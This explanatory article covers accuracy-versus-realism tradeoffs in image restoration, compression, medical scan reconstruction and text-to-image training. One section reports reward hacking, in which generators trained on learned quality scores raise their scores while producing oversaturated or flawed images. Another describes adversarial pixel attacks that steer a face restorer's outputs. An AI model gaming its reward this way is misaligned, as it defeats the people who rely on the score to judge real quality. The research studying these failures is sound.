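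3. By the triangle inequality, the distance from X* to the real distribution (P*) is at most the distance from X* to X̂ plus the distance from X̂ to the real distribution. The last of these is at most P, so X̂ is at least P* − P away from X*.

Together these give an error of at least D* + (P* − P)².

To reach the bound, start with the posterior mean and move its values onto the real distribution by the cheapest possible pairing. Call the result X̂₀. It has perfect realism, and its average squared distance from X* is exactly P*². Then average the two outputs:

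X̂ = (1 − P/P*) X̂₀ + (P/P*) X*

This estimate's root-mean-square distance is P* − P from X* and P from X̂₀, so it meets the limit on realism and has the lowest error that the three steps allow. The triangle inequality holds with equality because the averaged estimates lie on a straight path between X* and X̂₀, where the two shorter distances add up to the longer one.

Averaging the outputs of two estimators works better than picking one estimator at random for each input. The proof of convexity for the general curve used random choice, which also gives a valid estimator. In the Gaussian example, an even random choice between Y/2 and Y/√2 has an error of 0.543 and stays at least 0.134 from the real distribution. Averaging them with suitable weights gets within 0.134 at an error of 0.525.

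The extra error grows with the square of the distance moved toward a perfect match, so the first gains in realism add little error. Going halfway adds only a quarter of the extra error of a perfect match, which is why the error in the table rises only from 0.500 to 0.521.

### When the price approaches double

The formula also gives the factor-of-two bound. Pairing each real signal with its own posterior mean gives an average squared distance of D*. P*² is the smallest average squared distance over all pairings, so P*² ≤ D* and D(0) ≤ 2D*. In the Gaussian example, perfect realism adds about 6% to the minimum error when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 17% at 1 and 52% at 3, and the increase approaches 100% as the input becomes useless.

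Freirich and colleagues work out when posterior sampling achieves perfect realism with the least possible loss of accuracy. Roughly, the input has to determine some components of the signal exactly and carry no information about the rest. They consider this unlikely in practice, so posterior sampling usually loses more accuracy than it needs to in order to match the signal's distribution.

The input has often lost some components of an image completely, such as the finest texture in a shrunken photograph. Suppose the Gaussian signal had a second, independent component that Y did not record. The best guess for it is always 0, which gives an error of 1. To look real, the estimate must instead fill it with random numbers unrelated to the truth, which raises the error to 2. For both components together, the minimum error is 1.5, and perfect realism raises it to 2.586. Most of the increase comes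 from the second component.

### A matching distribution does not mean a more informative answer

The stretched estimate is the blurred one multiplied by 1.414. Anyone who has one can compute the other, so they contain the same information about the signal, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with the truth. The correlation is only 0.5 for a posterior sample and zero for a random signal. Yet the stretched estimate, the posterior sample and the random signal all have the same distribution as the true signal, so their W₂ distance from it is zero, and any other divergence would also give them a perfect score.

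A distributional score alone does not measure whether any answer is right, and a model can improve its score without extracting more information about the signal.

The stretched estimate is also too far from zero for every input except Y = 0. When Y = 2, for example, the true value averages 1, but the estimate is 1.41. Stretching gives the estimates the right spread across all inputs, but it exaggerates each one.

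A stricter requirement would make the outputs match the posterior for each input, instead of matching the real distribution overall. Neither the stretched estimate nor the random signal would meet it. Only posterior sampling would, with exactly double the minimum error. But repeated samples would show how uncertain the answer is, whereas the stretched estimate always gives the same number for the same input.

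### Moving along the curve without retraining

The averaging result means two trained models are enough to reach every balance between accuracy and realism. Freirich and colleagues tested this on 100 photographs by averaging the outputs of EDSR, a super-resolution network with low squared error, and ESRGAN, an adversarially trained one. The averages came closer to the estimated limit than the other algorithms tested. One average had almost the same root-mean-square error as an SRGAN model (18.15 against 18.09) but better realism. The researchers measured realism from the means and covariances of small image patches, which gives only a lower bound on the true W₂ distance.

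Methods from 2026 need only one model. *Flow Map Denoisers* uses a network that moves a noisy image an adjustable distance along a path towards the distribution of clean images. The network returns the posterior mean at the shortest distance, and its outputs follow the clean distribution at the longest. On the Gaussian signal above, increasing the distance changes the output from Y/2 to Y/√2, and the paper proves that every intermediate setting lies exactly on the optimal curve. The proof covers Gaussian signals with equal variance in every direction, so the evidence for photographs is experimental.

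*Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The method first searches for the most probable original image, in place of the posterior mean, which would take more computation. It then adds a chosen amount of noise to that image and runs the diffusion model to remove it, guided by the input. With no added noise, the output stays at the low-error end of the tradeoff, and with the maximum amount, the method becomes posterior sampling.

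| Method and task | Low-error setting: PSNR, FID | More realistic setting: PSNR, FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flow map, animal faces with 90% of pixels missing | 24.99, 13.49 | 23.23, 9.11 |
| Flow map, animal faces with motion blur | 25.40, 20.37 | 23.31, 14.04 |
| Added noise, everyday photographs enlarged fourfold | 25.03, 107.57 | 24.49, 87.20 |
| Added noise, everyday photographs with 50% of pixels missing | 28.14, 61.35 | 27.22, 92.23 |

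Higher PSNR means lower error, and lower FID means better realism, though FID values are comparable only within a row. In the first three rows, accuracy falls and realism improves, as the theory predicts. For the faces with missing pixels, the squared error rises by half.

In the last row both scores get worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low noise in that test, which leaves little doubt about the original, so an accurate reconstruction is mostly realistic too. That explains why there was little realism to gain, but a perfect posterior sampler should not have lost any. The loss more likely comes from the sampler being approximate, which they acknowledge as a limitation of the method. The flow map has a similar problem when a large square is missing from the image, because realism stops improving at the longest distances. It also takes about 10 days to train on eight GPUs, compared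 with 4 days for a standard flow model.

### A limit on transmitted bits

In compression, the designer chooses what information the receiver gets, subject to a limit on the number of bits. This adds a third quantity to the tradeoff. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, define

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the output carries about the original. A stricter limit on either distortion or realism can only raise the number of bits required. At a fixed number of bits, perfect realism again costs at most double the squared error.

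*Constructive Approaches to Perception-Aware Lossy Source Coding* (2026) gives an example in which the real signals are points on a circle and the sender can send only one bit. If the points are spread evenly and the bit indicates which half of the circle the point is in, the reconstruction with the least squared error is the average of that half. That average lies about 0.64 of the way from the centre to the edge, where there are no real signals. A realism constraint requires the reconstruction to be on the circle.

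For a standard Gaussian signal, a formula in Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, gives the lowest error with perfect realism at R bits per value:

D = 2^(−2R) + (1 − √(1 − 2^(−2R)))²

The first term is the minimum error without a realism constraint. At half a bit, the error is 0.5 without the constraint and 0.586 with perfect realism, as in the worked example, because an input with unit noise carries exactly half a bit about the signal. Perfect realism adds 47% to the error at a tenth of a bit, 7% at one bit and under 2% at two bits. Chen and Khisti report that Gaussian signals are the worst case, since any other signal with the same variance can do at least as well at each bitrate. *A Self-Coupling Gaussian Extremal Inequality for Information-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026) makes this comparison by applying the interpolation between extremes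 to a signal sent with limited bits.

These percentages apply when each value only has to look real by itself. If whole sequences of outputs must match real sequences, and the sender and receiver share no random numbers, perfect realism exactly doubles the error at every bitrate.

Realistic output can hide errors when bits are scarce. Blau and Michaeli trained 98 pairs of encoders and decoders on handwritten digits, with different bit limits and different weights on realism. At two bits per image, an encoder can send only four different messages to represent ten kinds of digit. The decoders trained for realism still produced clean, varied digits, but most of their outputs showed a different digit from the input.

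Wang, Bi and Zhang (2026), in *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion*, control bitrate, accuracy and realism with one pretrained diffusion model. The sender transmits a noisy version of the image, and the amount of noise sets the number of bits. The receiver removes the noise, using a second setting to balance accuracy against realism. On small photographs, the method had lower error and better realism than JPEG at similar bitrates. One model can cover ten bitrates and five balances, where some earlier systems would need 50 models. However, specialized systems sometimes beat it on a single measure, and the fastest are several times quicker. At low bitrates, the realistic setting gave vivid colours and sharp edges, but some details were unfaithful to the original. The low-error setting removed much of the false detail and left a smoother image.

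## Attacked image restorers and gamed quality scores

An image restorer can score well for both accuracy and realism and still be easy to manipulate. A small, deliberate change to its input may change its output a great deal, and neither score measures this because both are averages over inputs that nobody has tampered with. Training an image generator to raise a learned quality score can also produce images that score highly but that people dislike.

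### Realism without randomness

A restored image is *consistent* if degrading it again gives back the input. For example, shrinking an enlarged photograph should reproduce the small one. An inconsistent output cannot be the true original.

*Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2023) proves that only a posterior sampler is both perfectly consistent and perfectly realistic. The proof uses Bayes' rule, p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y). Perfect consistency means that the outputs have the same p(y | x) as real images, and perfect realism means that they have the same p(x). The whole right-hand side is then the same as for real images, so the outputs follow the posterior. A deterministic restorer gives one answer per input, so it can't match the posterior unless the input determines the original.

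It can come close, though. In their toy example, the original is a random point on a disk of radius 1, with every part of the disk equally likely. The input Y is the point's horizontal coordinate, and the restorer has to supply the vertical one. Consider the estimator

X̂ = (Y, √(1 − Y²) sin(aY))

It copies the first coordinate from the input, so every answer is consistent, and the square root keeps it on the disk. With a = 1, the answers form one gentle curve that leaves most of the disk empty. With a = 50, the curve oscillates about 16 times and passes close to every point on the disk.

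The zigzag makes the estimator very sensitive to small changes in Y. Near Y = 0, the slope of the second coordinate is a. If Y changes from 0 to 0.01, the second coordinate moves by 0.01 when a = 1 and by 0.48 when a = 50, which is almost half the disk's radius.

Ohayon and colleagues compared 1,000 outputs with 1,000 real points. They measured precision, the share of outputs that fall where real examples are found, and recall, the share of real examples that fall where outputs are found. Precision was nearly perfect for both values of a, but recall was nearly perfect only for a = 50 and much lower for a = 1. These scores make the zigzag look somewhat better than it is. A sine wave is near its peaks for much of its cycle, so the outputs cluster towards the edge of the disk however large a is. The curve also has no area, so its total variation distance from the real distribution is still 1.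 But real points are close to the curve, and an observer with a limited sample might not notice the difference.

A neural network trained on this problem with only an adversarial loss learned an erratic curve. When the researchers added a penalty for sensitivity, recall fell.

### A lower bound on sensitivity

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove a general version that also covers random degradations such as noise. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

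‖f(y₁) − f(y₂)‖ ≤ K ‖y₁ − y₂‖

holds for every pair of possible inputs. It is the largest change in output per unit change in input. Their *joint perceptual index* W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of pairs: restored images with their inputs, and original images with their inputs. A restorer with W = 0 is a posterior sampler.

The theorem assumes that the restorer is deterministic and that the input leaves the original uncertain. For any chosen limit on W, there are then positive constants m₁ and m₂ such that every restorer within the limit satisfies

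K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

As W approaches zero, K must grow without bound, because real pairs with nearly the same input include many different originals. A deterministic restorer can reproduce that variety only by giving very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. The theorem does not give the sizes of the constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate how unstable a particular restorer must be. For a moderate W, the right-hand side may even be negative, which makes the bound uninformative.

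The theorem depends on W comparing pairs. The stretched estimate Y/√2 from the Gaussian example has exactly the right distribution of outputs, but changes by at most 0.71 per unit of input. The theorem allows this because W is not small. The estimate is perfectly correlated with the input, while the real signal's correlation with the input is only 0.71. When Ohayon and colleagues trained networks on the same Gaussian problem, those that matched the real pairs more closely were more erratic.

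### Attacks on real restorers

Ohayon and colleagues then tested 14 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold, using 100 photographs under three kinds of degradation. The attack changed each input pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, with the changes chosen to alter the output as much as possible. They measured sensitivity as the average ratio of output change to input change, and estimated the joint index with a version of FID computed on pairs of image patches. Under all three degradations, algorithms with a better joint index tended to be more sensitive. The main plots leave out algorithms far from the tradeoff, which makes the trend look cleaner, but those algorithms don't contradict the theorem, because a restorer can be both unrealistic and unstable.

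A changed output may be another plausible original, so it is not necessarily bad. The harm is clearer when a second system makes decisions from the output. To show this, the researchers shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 by 32 pixels, added noise, and restored them with GFPGAN, a deterministic restorer with realistic output. The attack tried to make a gender classifier label the restored faces female. It could change each pixel by up to 16 levels, comparable to the added noise (a standard deviation of 10).

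A different classifier labelled 61.2% of the original photographs female, 63.3% of GFPGAN's normal restorations and 72.2% of its attacked ones. The attacked inputs looked almost unchanged, but some restored faces had gained makeup and jewellery. The researchers also trained another network, RRDB, on the same data with only a pixel-by-pixel loss. The share of its blurrier restorations labelled female fell from 59.1% to 56.9% under attack, so the attack failed. This result fits the theorem's prediction, but the two networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison alone cannot show that realism caused the weakness.

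### How randomness removes the conflict

A posterior sampler gets its variety from random numbers, so its output doesn't have to change much when the input changes slightly. In the Gaussian example, it outputs Y/2 plus fresh noise. If Y rises by 0.1 and the noise stays the same, the output rises by only 0.05, yet the pairs of input and output have exactly the same distribution as the real pairs. The disadvantage is still that its mean squared error is twice the minimum.

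Ohayon and colleagues tested this in 2023 on faces with the top three quarters missing. They trained networks with and without random numbers as an extra input, and with and without a penalty for sensitivity. All of the networks kept the visible quarter unchanged, so every output was consistent with the input. Stability in the table is the PSNR between normal and attacked outputs, so higher values mean the attack changed the output less.

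| Network | FID (lower is better) | Recall | Variation between answers to one input | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic, no penalty | 14.4 | 0.38 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Deterministic, penalty | 39.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 23.7 |
| Random, no penalty | 14.1 | 0.39 | 0.007 | 6.9 |
| Random, penalty | 19.3 | 0.27 | 0.105 | 26.2 |

The penalty made both kinds of network stable, but it ruined the deterministic network's realism. The random network lost some realism too, though far less.

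The third row is the most surprising, because that network had random numbers available but barely used them, and so was nearly as erratic as a deterministic one. The adversarial loss compared only the overall distributions of restored and real images, so it did not depend on whether the variety came from random numbers or from extreme sensitivity to the input. The sensitivity penalty favored random numbers, and adding randomness to a restorer is not enough unless something in training encourages the network to use it.

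The argument also assumes that a tiny change in the input barely changes the true posterior. If the posterior does change noticeably, a correct sampler's output distribution must change with it.

### Image generators trained on quality scores

Developers often train text-to-image generators further to raise a score from a second model, which was trained on people's choices between pairs of images. Two common scores, PickScore and HPS, are adapted from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. Each rates one image at a time, which makes it a pointwise reward, and training to maximize it produces results that resemble the over-optimization seen in language models.

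*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare images from the generator Stable Diffusion 3 before and after training on PickScore. The trained version did better on aesthetics but worse on image quality. Training on a reward for legible text made the images match the prompt better but look less attractive.

Other experiments found a similar pattern as training went on. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPS score kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that added people nobody had asked for and drifted towards an anime style. Its PickScore, which was not used in training, rose at first and then stalled or fell.

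In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on several rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid colours but less accurate objects. Training on a reward for detecting the requested objects produced simple, object-centred scenes that scored lower on aesthetics. Under every reward, the images contained structural errors such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets.

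To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as free of such errors and the other as flawed. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Two other quality scores, Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, did so in only 42% and 39% of pairs, so they usually rated the flawed image higher.

Their results also suggest that the damage depends on how good the generator already is. Training the smaller version of Janus-Pro on HPS raised its ratings from the language model GPT-4o from 0.38 to 0.61 for aesthetics and from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism. For the larger version, aesthetics rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47. This fits Blau and Michaeli's observation that accuracy measures become less trustworthy as restoration algorithms improve.

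The training method can amplify small flaws in a score. Many methods generate a group of images for one prompt, subtract the group's average score from each score, and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283. Their values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIP and HPS give nearly equal scores to images from the same prompt, so most of the training signal comes from differences that may mean nothing. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares images in pairs, which kept the differences larger and avoided the collapse.

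### Did stronger or combined scores help?

More accurate scores seem to help, but they don't solve the problem. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often four scores predict people's choices. CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and two newer scores, ICT and HP, about 88%. Training a generator on CLIP alone raised its CLIP score by 7.3% and lowered its HP score by 4.4%.

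They also proposed a method that sets separate targets for each prompt and drops scores that begin to fail. Human judges preferred its images to the untrained generator's 76% of the time, to those of a generator trained on HP alone 61% of the time, and to those of one trained on a weighted sum of all four scores 80% of the time. These comparisons are indirect, but they suggest that training on HP, the most accurate score, improved the generator and that training on the weighted sum did not.

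*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a single score. The researchers trained a model to score images using about five million human preference votes, then used that score to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev. The score kept rising, but an AI judge preferred even the best version to the original generator only 50.7% of the time. The images increasingly left out things requested in the prompt. An attractive image can earn a high overall score despite such omissions.

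Adding checklists helped much more, raising the win rate to 64.2%. The checklists covered whether the image contained everything requested and, for strict prompts, nothing else. With the checklists in place, training the preference score on more votes also helped. The win rate was 53.7% when the score was trained on only 10,000 votes.

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures and built detectors for two recurring faults, garbled text and unwanted photorealism. Using the detectors as an extra reward reduced the win rate to 52.6%, while using them as a veto gave 63.5%. The veto cancels any positive preference reward for a flagged image but gives no reward for passing, so the generator earns nothing extra by optimizing for the detectors.

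The veto did not raise the overall win rate, but the versions with and without it failed on different prompts. Averaging their weights gave a win rate of 66.0%. In blind public votes, the averaged model gained 69 Elo points over the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The version without detectors gained 57.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the checklists and the preference score together.

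Mao and colleagues instead kept retraining the score to rate reference images above the generator's current output. The adaptive critic from image restoration works the same way. People preferred one version's aesthetics to the original generator's 72.4% of the time. However, the reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the method pulls outputs towards that generator's style rather than towards real photographs.

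Most of these repairs work because the faults are visible in single images. A pointwise reward can penalize a duplicated limb once someone thinks to look for it, but it cannot protect variety in the same way, because variety is only visible across many images. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes collapse towards a few high-scoring patterns as a tendency of reward maximization itself.

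### Do networks accept too many images?

Tiny changes to a photograph, called adversarial perturbations, can also make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that a network accepts far too many images as examples of each concept.

For each class, such as "cat", they study the set of all images to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They sample the set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network is confident. They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary, using the participation ratio

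d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, d = 10.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. The set of such images that an ordinary classifier accepts as one class has about 3,060 dimensions, while the set of actual photographs of that class has about 10. CLIP takes larger images, made of 150,528 numbers, and the set it accepts as matching a text has more than 135,000 dimensions, even when the text is gibberish. Most images sampled from these sets look like noise to people.

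A set with so many dimensions is close to almost every image. A random image will usually miss a set in any direction where the set has no extent, and in the researchers' simplified model each such direction adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional sets to about 50 for a set with all 3,072 dimensions. If this account is right, networks with lower-dimensional sets should be harder to fool, and this held across 18 classifiers. The sets in the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. People could recognize samples only from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes in those networks.

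This adds a measure of how much the training loss leaves undetermined. A classifier's loss averages over the photographs in its training data, so it does not depend on whether the network calls a patch of noise a cat. With CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues found noise images with a similarity to the text of at least 0.6, twice what a matching photograph typically gets. This may also help explain why quality scores built on CLIP are easy to game. However, they did not test quality scores, and a generator that starts from natural-looking images tends to reach oversaturated ones before noise.

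The evidence that high dimension causes fragility is weaker. Fragility could instead cause the high measured dimension. If a network is easy to fool, a small adjustment to random noise makes it confident, so the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every dimension. The human side of the comparison is also narrower than the network's, because it includes only ordinary photographs, not everything people would accept as a cat. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so the study can't show whether doing so would make a network robust.

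The account also does not explain why some restorers are fragile. A restorer has no set of images that it accepts as a concept, and RRDB resisted an attack that worked on GFPGAN even though both received the same small images. According to the perception-robustness theorem, that difference comes from how closely each restorer's outputs match the posterior distribution.

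## Medical scans: realistic detail that was never there

Rewarding realism makes restored images sharper, but it can also add detail that the original never had. An invented eyelash in a holiday photograph is harmless, but invented detail in a medical scan may look like a disease the patient doesn't have, or realistic healthy tissue may replace a real tumour. Researchers call these errors *hallucinations*, though some use the word only for additions.

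Commercial scanners already use learned reconstruction. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the scanner takes fewer measurements and a network fills in the rest, which shortens the scan. In computed tomography (CT), the same approach allows a lower dose of X-rays. Conventional reconstructions of poor data tend to look noisy or streaky, so the radiologist can see that the data were poor. A network's output can look clean even when the data were poor. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) points out that people reading such a scan may therefore overestimate its diagnostic value.

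### An experiment that added and removed tumours

An early demonstration is *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), in which Cohen, Luck and Honari trained networks to translate one type of brain MRI, Flair, into another, T1. The two types show the same brain with different contrast, so a tumour in one should appear in the other.

The experiment used 1,700 synthetic image slices, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. The share of tumour images in the target T1 training set varied from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, with three kinds of network trained at each step. CycleGAN learned from unpaired images with an adversarial loss, and half the images in its Flair training set always contained tumours. A conditional adversarial network and a network that minimized only the absolute pixel error both learned from matched pairs. A separate classifier,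 80% accurate on real test images, then judged whether each translated image contained a tumour.

As the share of tumour images in the target set rose, so did the share of CycleGAN's translated images that were classified as containing tumours. Networks trained on healthy T1 images removed tumours from sick patients' scans, and those trained only on tumour images added tumours to healthy scans.

A faithful translator would produce tumours in half its outputs. If the target set contains none, any visible tumour identifies an image as fake, and an ideal judge could tell real images from translated ones at least 75% of the time. Removing every tumour eliminates this difference. If 80% of the target images have tumours, matching that share requires adding tumours to at least 60% of the healthy scans. The adversarial loss therefore penalises preserving the correct diagnosis whenever the two tumour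 shares differ. When they are equal, moving a tumour from one patient to another doesn't affect the loss, because the overall distribution stays the same.

As a safeguard, CycleGAN trains a second network to recover the original Flair image from the translation. But the translated image can contain traces too faint to show a tumour that still let the second network rebuild it. Training on paired images helped more than this safeguard. Diagnoses based on the conditional network's outputs were more stable, although its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumour images in the training set. The pixel-error network was the least biased. It failed clearly only when its training set had no tumours, and it could translate healthy scans even after training only on tumour images, probably because those images also contain healthy tissue.

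The all-or-nothing training sets were deliberately extreme. Cohen, Luck and Honari acknowledged in a presentation that the dataset's artificial tumours were in otherwise healthy brains. They advised against letting doctors interpret such translations directly, but did not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

### Correct statistics still produce false findings

A better training set would not remove the problem. Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% probability of a small lesion given their scan data, and exactly 10 of them have one. Suppose also that a lesion has brightness 1 and healthy tissue has brightness 0.

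| Image shown | Lesions missed | Lesions invented | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable image | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Posterior mean | a faint mark, brightness 0.1, in all 100 scans | | 0.09 |
| One posterior sample | 9 on average | 9 on average | 0.18 |

The posterior sampler shows a lesion in about 10 scans, which is the right number, but usually in the wrong patients. Although it uses the correct probabilities, it leads to almost twice as many wrong diagnoses as showing the most probable image. Its squared error is twice the minimum, as it is for any posterior sampler.

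### The tradeoff between uncertainty and realism

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a related result about how unpredictable a restorer's errors are. They measure unpredictability by *entropy power*, which is the variance that Gaussian noise would need in each dimension to have the same entropy. The *inherent uncertainty* of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original X once the input Y is known:

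U = N(X | Y) = (1/2πe) exp(2h(X | Y)/d)

Here h is the remaining entropy and d is the number of dimensions, such as pixels. If the posterior is a one-dimensional Gaussian, U is its variance. The uncertainty of a restorer with output X̂ is N(X̂ − X | Y), the entropy power of its error.

Their measure of perceptual quality compares outputs with the posterior for each input, so perfect quality requires posterior sampling. The theorem states that the uncertainty is then at least 2U. The proof uses the entropy power inequality, which says that the entropy power of a sum of independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Given Y, the output and the original are independent, so

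N(X̂ − X | Y) ≥ N(X̂ | Y) + N(X | Y)

If X̂ follows the posterior, both terms on the right equal U.

In the earlier Gaussian example, U is 0.5. Adding fresh noise of variance v to the best estimate gives an uncertainty of 0.5 + v. For a posterior sample, v is 0.5, so the uncertainty is 1, or 2U.

The tradeoff with distortion follows because, for a given variance, a Gaussian error has the most entropy. The mean squared error per pixel of an unbiased restorer is therefore at least its uncertainty, so raising the minimum uncertainty also raises the lower bound on squared error. The stretched estimate Y/√2 can have a lower error than a posterior sample because it matches only the overall distribution.

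However, this kind of uncertainty does not measure how many findings are false. A deterministic restorer adds no randomness, so its uncertainty is always U, the lowest possible value, even if it draws the same tumour on every scan.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues tested 16 super-resolution algorithms on 100 photographs and measured perceptual quality with three automatic scores. No algorithm combined low uncertainty with high quality, and among the best ones, small gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. They found a similar pattern when they used a diffusion model at 11 settings to fill in missing parts of images, although uncertainty varied by only about 3%.

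These tests support the theorem less directly than they appear to. Entropy is hard to estimate for whole images, so the researchers used an upper bound based on the covariance of the errors. Under the theorem's definition, all deterministic algorithms have equal uncertainty, but the bound differed between them in the tests. The bound is closely related to squared error, so the results largely reproduce the known conflict between accuracy and realism.

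### Measuring false and missing structure

Standard accuracy scores barely register a small lesion. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate how much PSNR changes if a lesion disappears:

change in decibels = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

where f is the lesion's share of the brain's volume and r is the squared error inside the lesion divided by the error elsewhere. A stroke lesion of 100 cubic millimetres, nearly 6 millimetres across, takes up about 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if the error there is 100 times the background error, PSNR changes by only 0.03 decibels.

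Checking the output against the measurements does not solve this. An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, and a fast scan skips many of them. Detail made only of skipped frequencies can appear or disappear without changing the measurements. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), researchers added details taken from annotated abnormalities to scans. The network's reconstructions barely changed, so real abnormalities like these would have been missing from them.

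*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more local test that staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed. The test divides the restored image and a full-quality reference into small patches and measures how well each pair agrees, from coarse shapes to fine detail. If a pair stops agreeing at too coarse a level, the test flags the patch. The researchers set the cutoff using errors they had already identified.

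| Restoration | PSNR | Patches flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CT enlarged fourfold by interpolation | 33.9 | 36.8% |
| CT enlarged by SRGAN | 36.7 | 3.7% |
| CT enlarged by SR-WGAN | 39.9 | 4.2% |
| MRI, full data, standard method | 30.5 | 1.0% |
| MRI, half the data, standard method | 29.2 | 11.2% |
| MRI, a third of the data, standard method | 27.7 | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the data, U-Net network | 28.2 | 21.9% |

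SR-WGAN had better PSNR than SRGAN but slightly more flagged patches, some of which may be false alarms. Both networks did worse on sharper CT images unlike their training data, where 7.5% and 6.5% of patches were flagged. In the MRI test, U-Net did better than the standard method when both used the same data, but it had about twice as many flagged patches as the standard method with half the data.

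Interpolation only blurs the image, but it has the highest rate in the table because the test counts lost detail as well as invented detail. Some of the errors flagged in the networks' outputs could mislead a doctor. For example, SRGAN made fatty tissue look like air, and radiologists check for even small amounts of air where it shouldn't be. The evidence is limited to one CT patient and four MRI images. The test also requires a full-quality reference, which a hospital using fast scans would not normally have.

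### What radiologists found

Reader studies, in which radiologists examine the images, come closer to measuring what matters for patients. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), readers compared reconstructed scans of newborns with fully sampled ones. The model rarely removed structure, but it added slight structure in a small percentage of cases. The researchers did not test whether these additions changed any diagnosis.

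*Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, a study of stroke patients and controls, gives more reason for concern. Four readers found lesions easier to see in the patients' scans with learned reconstruction than with an older method, although the difference was not significant for one. But all four gave the controls higher lesion scores with learned reconstruction too. One neuroradiologist's average score for controls rose from 1.42 to 2.08, and the share of controls this reader considered more than 75% likely to have a lesion rose by 16 percentage points. The software may not have added false detail, since greater contrast could also make harmless variation look suspicious.

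Other results are more encouraging. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, a newer learned method reduced false positives for all three readers, from 95 to 72, 166 to 133 and 71 to 39, with no significant change in sensitivity. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2*-Weighted Images*, false positives for tiny brain bleeds fell for two readers but rose from 20 to 39 for the third. Both studies compared one learned method with another, so they don't show whether either method is safer than a conventional scan.

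Weaker study designs can make a method look safer than the evidence warrants. Three radiologists judged the reconstructions in *PaDIS-MRI* (2025) diagnostically superior in 91.7% of cases, but their preference doesn't measure how often the reconstructions contained false findings. For *MK-ResRecon* (2026), one radiologist checked 80 generated volumes and found no invented lesions in the healthy cases. Even if all 80 had been healthy, that result would be compatible with invented lesions in nearly 4% of healthy cases.

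Few studies record both a reader assessment and a pixel-based accuracy score on the same data. Of the 263 brain MRI studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, 57 included human readers, and only 18 recorded both measures. Among the 80 studies of generative models, 39% mentioned hallucination or instability, but only 11% used readers. These are minimum figures, because the reviewers classified studies mainly from titles and abstracts.

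### Which error matters more?

No regulator or professional body appears to have ranked whether invented or missed findings are worse in reconstructed scans. Definitions of "hallucination" also differ. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) counts both invented and disappearing lesions. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), a position statement, counts only inventions. It calls omissions "illusions" and treats them as clinically significant but outside its scope.

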